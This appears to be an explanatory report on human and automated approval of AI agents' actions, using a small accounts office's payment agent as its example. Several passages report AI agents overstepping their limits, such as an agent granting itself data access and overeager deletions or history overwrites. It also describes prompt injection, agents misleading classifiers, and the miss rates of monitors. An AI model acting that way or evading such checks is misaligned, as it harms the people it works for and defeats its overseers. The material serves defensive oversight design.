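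In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of decision for a wilderness, where development would be irreversible and the benefits of preservation would become clearer over time. They showed that a planner who takes future learning into account has an extra reason to wait, even without being averse to risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines this extra value, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. In the example, that is €92 before subtracting the cost of the hold, because waiting without learning anything would be worth nothing.

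Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related option value that business economists use for investments. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning if the choice stays open, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of keeping it open.

### A 24-hour hold on payments

The accounts office could have its payment software hold each payment for 24 hours before sending it to the bank. The agent would prepare payments a day earlier so none arrived late, and urgent ones would go to the clerk. The clerk would see about 23 waiting payments on an average day and could cancel any of them without help from the bank or the supplier.

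If the clerk spends ten seconds on each payment, the check takes about 83 minutes a month and costs €42, leaving about €5,500 a year of the saving in the clerk's time. Suppose the office catches 80% of the agent's additional wrong payments during the hold and recovers none of the rest. The average additional wrong payment would then cost €300 instead of €1,500, and it would take about 18 a year to cancel out the saving, compared with four without the hold. If the office caught only 20%, it would take between four and five, and the delay would hardly be worthwhile.

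The office can't assume that 24 hours will reveal 80% of mistakes. A duplicate might stand out on the clerk's list, but a supplier who doesn't receive a payment may take weeks to complain. The software could speed this up by telling the supplier, "We will pay €900 tomorrow to the account ending in 4417." It should use contact details that the agent can't edit, or the notice might go to a fraudster who supplied the account number.

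The hold should be counted in working hours. Otherwise, a payment queued on Friday afternoon would go out on Saturday, when nobody is there to cancel it. The agent must also be unable to shorten the hold or change a payment during it.

Before releasing a payment, the software should repeat its checks, because the facts may have changed. If the clerk marks an invoice as disputed during the hold, the software should stop the payment. Mohammadi and colleagues' system similarly cancels a waiting action when the information behind it has changed. The office also needs a rule for payments still in the queue when someone shuts the agent down.

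## Does approval by a person catch harmful actions?

Under the 24-hour hold, a payment goes out unless the clerk cancels it. An approval gate instead holds the action until a person or another system allows it. If the clerk is away, the office pays late instead of paying wrongly. But the gate doesn't stop a bad payment that the clerk approves, and in experiments people have approved many harmful actions.

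### What a sound gate needs

Banks faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, follows a principle called "What You See Is What You Sign". Under this principle, a person who authorises a transfer should be able to see the account and the amount.

In the accounts office, the approval screen for the cleaning company's invoice might look like this:

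| Part | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Target | The cleaning company, account ending in 4417 |
| Current state | Invoice unpaid; all earlier payments went to an account ending in 8020 |
| Exact change | Send €900 today |
| Validity | This payment only, until 6 p.m. |

Without the second row, the clerk would see a familiar supplier and an ordinary amount. The payment software should fill in the screen from its own records, because an agent that has misread an invoice will probably describe the payment wrongly too. The software should also refuse any payment that lacks an approval, whatever the agent does. OWASP recommends that each approval cover a single transaction and expire after a limited time.

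The agent must also be unable to approve its own actions. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing an agent that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that the data's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the agent tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala recommends confirming riskier requests with something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a security key. In the accounts office, a password would be a poor choice if the clerk still kept it in the shared folder, where the agent could find it.

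Some gates also let the approver correct an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask a person for confirmation or hand over control so that the person can change the details. The clerk could then replace the new account number with the old one instead of refusing the payment.

### When the action changes after approval

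Suppose at 10:00 the clerk approves payment of the cleaning company's invoice to the account ending in 8020. At 10:20 the agent reads an email about a change of bank and updates the account number in the company's supplier record. At 10:30 the payment software looks up the number and sends €900 to the new account. The log shows a genuine approval, but it was for a payment to the old account.

A person's approval becomes outdated if what they checked changes before the agent acts. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the version in which the agent itself checks a file or web page, which then changes, and the agent acts on its outdated copy.

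The solution is to store the exact payment details with the approval and compare them with the payment just before it is made. European payment law already requires something similar. Under *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the payer must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates the code.

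The law also covers batches, which matters to an office with 500 payments a month. The European Banking Authority explains in *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* that the code must be tied to the batch's total and to every payee. Adding, removing or changing one account number voids the code. As worded, this rule would not necessarily catch a swap of amounts between two payees, because the total and the list of payees would stay the same, so the office's software should also lock each amount.

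Defences inside the agent have helped less. *Mind the Gap* (2025) combined three of them, including one that merges the check and the action into a single tool so that nothing can change between them. Together, they reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8% in a test of 66 tasks. Payment software that compares the details itself can refuse every mismatch.

The 24-hour hold leaves more time for details to change after approval. The office could shorten that time by asking for approval at the end of the hold, when suppliers have also had a day to object.

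### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Even a well-designed approval step depends on the person using it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported an experiment on how well people review an agent's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

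The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%) and approved it in the other 910. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89%.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it published the study while announcing that an AI model would replace most permission prompts in its own product. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

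Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. For this group, the sampling error in the overall figure is only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that the figure applies to people doing their own work.

If it does, the accounts office would be most at risk on the last afternoon of the month, when the clerk may have 80 drafts to approve. The clerk would review the last 30 after the point at which the testers blocked one dangerous command in 20.

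### Rejected commands and rejected plans

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of requests for a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people read plans and are willing to reject them, but it doesn't show that they are better at finding danger in plans than in single actions. A user might reject a plan because it is too long or because they have thought of a better approach.

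A 3% rejection rate isn't necessarily low, either. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.1% of commands as dangerous. The planted command is much stronger evidence of poor review because Anthropic knew it should be refused. Nobody has reported a similar test with dangerous plans in Claude Code.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Participants could correct an agent's plan and its individual steps, which helped to fix errors. But they sometimes trusted plans that sounded plausible and were wrong, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. A clerk might similarly approve "pay all overdue suppliers" without thinking of the disputed invoices.

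### Habituation before AI agents

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many harmless ones. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied similar behaviour on phones in *Android Permissions*, surveying 308 Android users and observing another 25 in a laboratory. Each time users installed an app, they could read which permissions it requested and cancel the installation. In both studies, only 17% paid attention to these permissions.

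People can have preferences about permissions despite this low figure. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues recorded how apps used permissions on the phones of 36 people, then interviewed them. At least 80% would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of requests. The researchers warned that frequent requests in harmless situations could lead people to approve everything, but they did not measure this effect.

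Hospitals have a related problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions. Doctors override many of the warnings, often correctly, because they already know about the interaction or it doesn't matter for that patient. But an important warning looks like all the others, so doctors may override it too.

People who use AI agents often turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. A short command can run a long script, so even an attentive user may not know what they are approving.

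### Independent studies of people overseeing agents

Other researchers have found higher catch rates than Anthropic did, though under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the actions that overreached.

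Approval depended heavily on the action. People approved 88% of the agent's unrequested calls to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% of its public posts saying that the user was travelling. They also approved about a third of its attempts to read bank transactions, buy a lounge pass or permanently delete an old timesheet. Some of these actions are mild, so the 40.3% figure is not a rate for serious harm.

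Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better approval screen helps people catch harmful actions in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from supplier invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so a person who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

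They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
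| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen linked the earlier steps to the pending action and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it is uncertain whether organising that information helped further. After adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen.

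In a real office, software would also have to identify the consequence before showing it to the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A reviewer who relied on its statements would get no warning about the violations it missed.

People do worse when they aren't expecting trouble. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. Among people who saw a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. The share was 20.0% with a constant reminder and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious. People with technical expertise did no better than others. These figures don't show how many people would have blocked the agent's actions. The paper also gives inconsistent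 group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain.

Differences in the share of harmful actions may explain part of the gap in catch rates between the studies. Half the actions were harmful in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and more than a third in Yan's, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The participants, tasks and definitions of harm also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this. But harmful payments would be rare in the accounts office too, so it would be risky to plan on the higher catch rates.

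### When review pays for itself

Review is worth its cost if

chance of harm × catch rate × loss > cost of the review

The loss is the amount the office would not otherwise recover. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is harmful and the office recovers nothing. Reviewing a payment is then worth:

| Payment | Catch rate 5% | Catch rate 13.6% | Catch rate 75.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,500 | €0.08 | €0.20 | €1.14 |
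| €5,000 | €0.25 | €0.68 | €3.79 |
| €60,000 | €3.00 | €8.16 | €45.48 |

The middle column uses the overall result from Anthropic's testers, and the last column uses the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. The clerk's time costs €30 an hour, or €0.50 a minute, so at a catch rate of 13.6% it is worth having the clerk spend up to 24 seconds checking an average payment and up to 16 minutes checking the largest. At that catch rate, the 24-hour hold would hardly be worth the delay unless suppliers responded to the advance notice of each payment.

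A better screen may be worth the extra reading time. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took 17 seconds longer with the last screen than with the short description. They refused 31 percentage points more of the harmful requests, but also about 6 points more of the harmless ones. For a €1,500 payment, the extra protection would be worth €0.46. The extra time would cost €0.14, and wrong refusals would add €0.06 if each took two minutes of the clerk's time. The benefit would exceed the cost, as long as the screen helped as much when harmful payments were rare.

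The chance of harm is the least certain number in the calculation, and it varies between payments. If one in 50 changes of bank account were fraudulent, reviewing a €900 payment to a changed account would be worth €2.45 even at a catch rate of 13.6%, or 12 times as much as reviewing an ordinary payment of €1,500. The office should therefore apply the rule separately to each kind of payment. It should also assume a higher chance of harm for large payments than their share of honest mistakes suggests, because an attacker would choose the amount.

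Human review can be a large part of an agent's cost. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology officer at the software company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Pan adds that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if it rarely changes anything. The rule does not account for its value for those purposes.

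### Fewer gates in better places

Asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500. In the second, each routine request uses some of the attention the person needs to catch a dangerous one. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has argued for sending people only the actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome. The same document cites researchers at Google DeepMind who expect attackers to exploit approval fatigue.

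Yan's study suggests that reducing the number of requests isn't enough to improve people's judgment. In one group, a model automatically approved eight of the harmless actions, so participants saw only ten requests, including all seven excessive ones. They approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed all 18 actions. A third group wrote rules in advance, mostly chose to have the agent ask them, and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw. The simulated day involved only a few minutes of decisions, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue over a month. The results suggest that people also need clearer information about what they are approving.

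Checks during a task can also save time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model to determine when an agent should pause for a check, weighing the time the check takes against the time needed to find and redo faulty work later. In a test with 48 people, pausing at those points made tasks 13.54% faster than checking only at the end, and 81% preferred it. The model minimises time, so it would need a separate allowance for irreversible errors.

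For the accounts office, this suggests one daily approval for the batch of about 23 payments, tied to each payment's account and amount. The screen could list unusual payments first, such as a bill much higher than the supplier's usual one, followed by a short list of ordinary payments. A changed bank account, a first payment to a new supplier or an invoice above the agent's €5,000 limit would need a separate approval. Someone who only glanced at the daily list could still catch the payments most likely to cause a serious loss.

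*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) offers some support for making agents stop and ask for confirmation before severe actions. People supervising an agent on websites tended to accept its choices and lose sight of other parts of the page. But they almost always examined an action, such as placing an order, when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it.

The choice of approver matters too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, splitting long periods of oversight among several people, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving. An office with one clerk can't do much of this, and the clerk benefits from approving quickly because they can go home sooner. The owner could at least approve the largest payments and any changes of bank account.

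### Testing the gate with planted cases

A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether an approval step works. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding faults varied considerably. Participants in Yan's study likewise felt in control under all three systems.

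The owner won't learn the catch rate quickly from real payments either. If one payment in 1,000 were harmful, the office would have about six a year and might never discover the ones it missed. The owner could instead plant two false payments a month, such as a duplicate, a payment on a disputed invoice or a payment to a supplier with a new account number. The payment software must block them even if the clerk approves them. The clerk should know that there will be tests, but not when.

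After ten months, the office would have 20 results. If the clerk caught 16, the true catch rate would probably be between 56% and 94%, and if the clerk caught three, between 3% and 38%. These ranges are wide but still distinguish a useful approval step from a poor one. The owner should also count the harmless payments that the clerk refuses, because a clerk who refused every payment would catch all the harmful ones.

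The tests would make bad payments about five times as common, which may keep the clerk more alert. If so, the measured catch rate would hold only while the tests continued. If the rate stayed low even during the tests, the office should rely on the limits in its payment software for ordinary invoices and use the clerk's time to phone suppliers whose bank details have changed.

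## Can another AI model do the approving?

An automated approver is an AI model that allows or blocks another model's actions in place of a person. It can check every payment at any hour without getting tired. In Anthropic's tester study, the testers' block rate fell as sessions went on, but the approving model's did not. The accounts office could have a model check all 500 monthly payments and leave only the blocked ones to the clerk.

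The best-documented automated approver is auto mode, a setting in Claude Code. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode divides the agent's tool calls into three tiers:

| Tool calls | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files, and anything covered by a user's own narrow rules | They run without review |
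| Writing or editing files inside the project folder | They run without review, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version |
| Everything else, such as system commands, web requests and starting other agents | A classifier allows or blocks each one |

The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the original version, with instructions for sorting calls into "allow" and "block". It starts with a fast check that gives a one-word answer and blocks when in doubt. If the answer is "block", the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before it decides. Anthropic found that the fast check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and the careful check reduced this to 0.4%. But the careful check also allowed some dangerous calls that the fast check had blocked, which raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

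The classifier's instructions are to judge a command by its real effect and to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. They include more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, disabling logs or skipping a review. Users can add rules and exceptions, and name the systems they trust.

Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It withholds the agent's explanations because the agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It withholds tool outputs, such as the contents of files and web pages, because attackers can plant instructions there. When Anthropic included both, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. When it withheld the user's messages too, leaving only the tool calls, the classifier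 missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

However, the classifier can lack information it needs. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. In the accounts office, a similar approver would receive the clerk's instruction to "pay the outstanding invoices" and the agent's request to send €60,000, but not the email in which the clerk disputed the invoice.

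Auto mode has two further checks. A separate program scans tool outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. The classifier also reviews any task the agent hands to another agent, because the second agent would otherwise treat the instructions as coming from the user.

After a block, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the program stops. This matters for unattended work. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) counts such work among the main risks, since a scheduled task can run with every connected credential while a classifier approves its actions.

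### The error rates Anthropic reported

In March 2026, Anthropic published results from three sets of data:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| 52 real overeager actions | Allowed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allowed 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include any that everybody overlooked.

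In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user might have said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent tried to overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier identified the overwriting as dangerous but treated the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

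Consent is probably harder to judge than danger, because danger is often visible in the command, while consent depends on what a person meant by a few words. An approver in the accounts office would easily notice that €60,000 is a large payment. But to decide whether "outstanding" includes a disputed invoice, it would have to answer the same question the agent had just got wrong.

*Ajar* (2026), an independent study of defences for agents, also suggests that auto mode gives great weight to the user's words. When its researchers put the instruction for a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they tried. That is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but if the office's software passed suppliers' emails to the agent as user messages, a supplier could gain the clerk's authority.

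Anthropic published further results in August. The classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands in the tester study, so it missed a smaller share than in March. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous and the March cases were often ambiguous, so the lower miss rate doesn't show that the classifier had improved.

Better evidence of improvement comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. In that group, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to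 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, so neither rate estimates how often the classifier misses attacks in ordinary use.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

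### An independent test of ambiguous permissions

The highest published miss rate for auto mode comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 instructions for four kinds of maintenance work, such as cancelling old jobs or restarting a service. The instructions varied in how clear they were, how many targets they could refer to and how much was at stake. An agent in auto mode followed them in a test environment, and the researchers compared its 253 changes with what each instruction authorised:

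| Changes counted | Unauthorised changes allowed | Authorised changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Changes the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that needed no review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Part of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from file edits that the classifier never reviewed. Auto mode allows edits inside a project because programmers can usually reverse them. But in this test, the project folder also held records that represented running jobs and stored data, so editing a file could amount to deleting something in use.

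The cases were also much harder. Anthropic collected its 52 actions from everyday work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, often with similar names. The classifier doesn't receive tool outputs, so it probably lacked some information it needed to tell the targets apart.

One task, deleting old stored files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, the miss rate would be 64%. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. An AI model labelled which changes were unauthorised, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

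Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because a miss rate depends on the cases as well as the approver. Their test also predates the improvements Anthropic reported in August. Even so, the approver helped little overall on these tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no approver.

The accounts office's work partly resembles both sets of cases. Most invoices are routine, but an approver would have to tell disputed invoices from agreed ones, and the two can look just alike.

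### Do guardrails honour authorisation?

An approver can score well on a test of dangerous actions by blocking anything that looks risky, such as every refund. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, designed a test that this strategy would fail. Each of their 50 scenarios pairs one operation with four sets of evidence about who had permission, two that make the operation lawful and two that make it forbidden. For example, a refund might be lawful while an employee has delegated authority to make it, and forbidden after the employer withdraws that authority.

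They tested eight guardrails, meaning models or programs that check an agent's actions, on 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. The test didn't include auto mode or OpenAI's Auto-review. Two guardrails classified all 160 requests correctly. Another, which screens for harmful content, allowed every lawful request but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A refund contains no offensive or dangerous text, so such a filter is unlikely to block it.

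Some guardrails blocked actions without making a decision. One small model, asked for a detailed answer in a fixed format, gave no usable answer to 117 to 124 of the 160 requests in each run. Each failure stopped the operation, so counting blocked actions would have made the model look strict. Forcing it to use the format fixed the missing answers, but it still approved up to six forbidden requests in a run.

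If the accounts office tests an approver, it should use matched cases, such as the same €900 payment before and after the clerk withdraws approval. It should also count failures to answer separately from refusals.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI takes a different approach in Codex, its coding agent, which works in a sandbox that limits the files and networks it can use. The agent has to ask for approval to go beyond those limits. Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this changes only the reviewer and leaves the sandbox's limits in place. As in auto mode, the reviewer doesn't check actions that the agent is already allowed to take.

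The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, although it rarely does. In the accounts office, a reviewer like this could read the email about the disputed invoice, but it would also read any instructions a supplier had planted in an email.

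OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions by itself, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. Auto-review therefore has to judge consent as well as risk. If it refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed in a turn, it ends the agent's turn. The user can approve a refused action for one more attempt, but the reviewer checks that attempt too and can refuse it.

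*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

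The reviewer approved 99.1% of a separate sample of actions that users had approved. It may have been right not to approve some of the other 0.9%, since people approve harmful actions too. It refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. It caught 99.3% of planted instructions involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads, but 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

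A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs allows a rough comparison between agents with and without an approver. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of several agents with planted instructions. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% of the time when it had full access. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% did when those models had no approver. The Claude result is weak evidence about auto mode because the models resisted almost every attack without it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

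Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Testers found ways to mislead it into approving actions. It also isn't meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox.

### What the error rates mean when harm is rare

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful. With auto mode's March error rates of 0.4% and 17%, the results would be:

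| | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful calls | About 2 | About 8 |
| 9,990 harmless calls | About 9,950 | About 40 |

About five in every six blocks would be false alarms, even though the approver was right about more than 99% of the calls. A person who checked every block would examine 48 calls instead of 10,000. But most of those would be harmless, so approval fatigue could still set in. The person would also never see the two harmful calls that the approver let through.

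If only one call in 10,000 were harmful, the approver would still block about 40 of the harmless ones. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on how many calls are harmless, so it barely changes as an agent becomes safer.

The accounts office sends 6,000 payments a year. If six were harmful and the March rates applied, an approver would stop five of them and block about 24 harmless payments. At €1,500 each, stopping five would save around €7,500, assuming the office couldn't otherwise recover the money. At the rates that Ji and colleagues found, the approver would stop about one harmful payment, saving about €1,700. It would also block nearly 1,200 harmless ones, which would take the clerk 40 hours to handle and cost about €1,200. The approver would be very useful at the March rates but barely worth having at the rates Ji and colleagues found. Both sets of rates come from computer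 work, so the office can't use either to predict how an approver would perform on payments.

These calculations also treat each harmful payment as a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If an approver misses 17% of attempts and judges each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% for three attempts and 61% for five. Handing control back to a person after repeated blocks limits the number of tries.

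### Why two models may miss the same cases

Adding a second approver seems an easy way to catch what the first one misses. If both approvers must allow an action, the share of harmful actions that get through is

share that A misses × share of those that B also misses

If approvers A and B each miss 17% of the actions they should block and their errors are unrelated, only 2.9% get through both. But if B misses 11 of every 12 actions that A misses, 15.6% get through, so adding B barely helps.

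Jing and colleagues measured this with 1,215 requests to which permission software had already given the correct answers. They tested two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model and gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI publishes for such checks:

| Reviewers that must all approve | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Lawful requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen | 261 | 656 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
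| Large Qwen | 1 | 757 |
| Small Qwen and Safeguard | 11 | 503 |
| Large Qwen and small Qwen | 1 | 648 |
| Large Qwen and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Of the 12 forbidden requests that Safeguard approved, small Qwen also approved 11. If their errors had been unrelated, it would have approved about seven. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some requests are difficult for both models. Adding Safeguard to large Qwen prevented large Qwen's one wrong approval but caused 171 more lawful requests to be refused. Large Qwen was better alone unless a single wrong approval would have been extremely harmful.

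Approvers can fail in the same way because they lack the same information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that a command can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another, because its effect depends on the programs it starts. Approvers that read only the command will all miss this difference. The researchers built a system that runs each command in a sandbox, shows an approving model what changed, and reverses the changes if the model refuses.

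In tasks where a tool concealed harmful behaviour, damage occurred in 7.8% of runs with this system and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. This system wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. One of the six was auto mode, but Wu and colleagues replaced its classifier with a different model, so the result doesn't measure the version that Anthropic offers. The system also can't reverse anything that leaves the sandbox, such as a bank transfer. The accounts office could instead have its payment software work out the exact payee, account and amount and send those details to the approver.

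Two models can also interpret words the same way, especially if they are the same model or learned from similar text. In the accounts office, an agent and an approver built on the same model might both take "outstanding" to include disputed invoices. The agent that Ji and colleagues tested ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic said its classifier runs on the same model. We can't tell from their test whether sharing a model contributed to the misses.

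A person may not catch what the model misses either. In Anthropic's tester study, people blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed. Having both review every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

The accounts office would therefore gain more from an approver that sees different evidence than from one that rereads the same text. The approver could receive the ledger's record of disputes and the supplier's past payments, and the agent must not be able to edit these records. The payment software should still enforce the fixed limits.

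An approving model is also much easier to test than a clerk. The office could alter 300 old invoices, for example by duplicating them or changing the account number, and run them all through the model in an afternoon without sending any money. If the model missed 51, its true miss rate on cases like these would probably be between 13% and 22%, a far narrower range than ten months of planted payments would give for the clerk. The office should then check how many of the missed invoices the agent would also have paid, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes either model.

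## Can the agent be stopped reliably and at once?

Neither a clerk nor an approving model will catch every bad payment, so someone may have to stop the agent while it is working. Shutdown means ending the agent's ability to act and stopping any actions it has already queued or handed to other systems. The stop delay is the time from the first harmful action until no further harmful action can take effect.

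### Where the time goes

Someone has to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent and send the order, and then the order has to take effect. In the accounts office, this might take three minutes:

| Part of the delay | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The clerk sees unfamiliar payments on the screen | 60 seconds |
| Deciding | The clerk opens an invoice and concludes that something is wrong | 60 seconds |
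| Sending the order | The clerk logs in to the payment software and presses "stop" | 40 seconds |
| Taking effect | The software finishes the current payment and refuses the next | 20 seconds |

This assumes the clerk is watching. If the agent went wrong at the start of the clerk's lunch hour, it could send all 500 of the month's payments before the clerk came back.

Noticing a problem can be the slowest step in stopping an agent. Some problems are never detected, and a fast stop button doesn't help with those. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested its monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The system missed the same 20 attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results don't show how much the system would miss in ordinary use.

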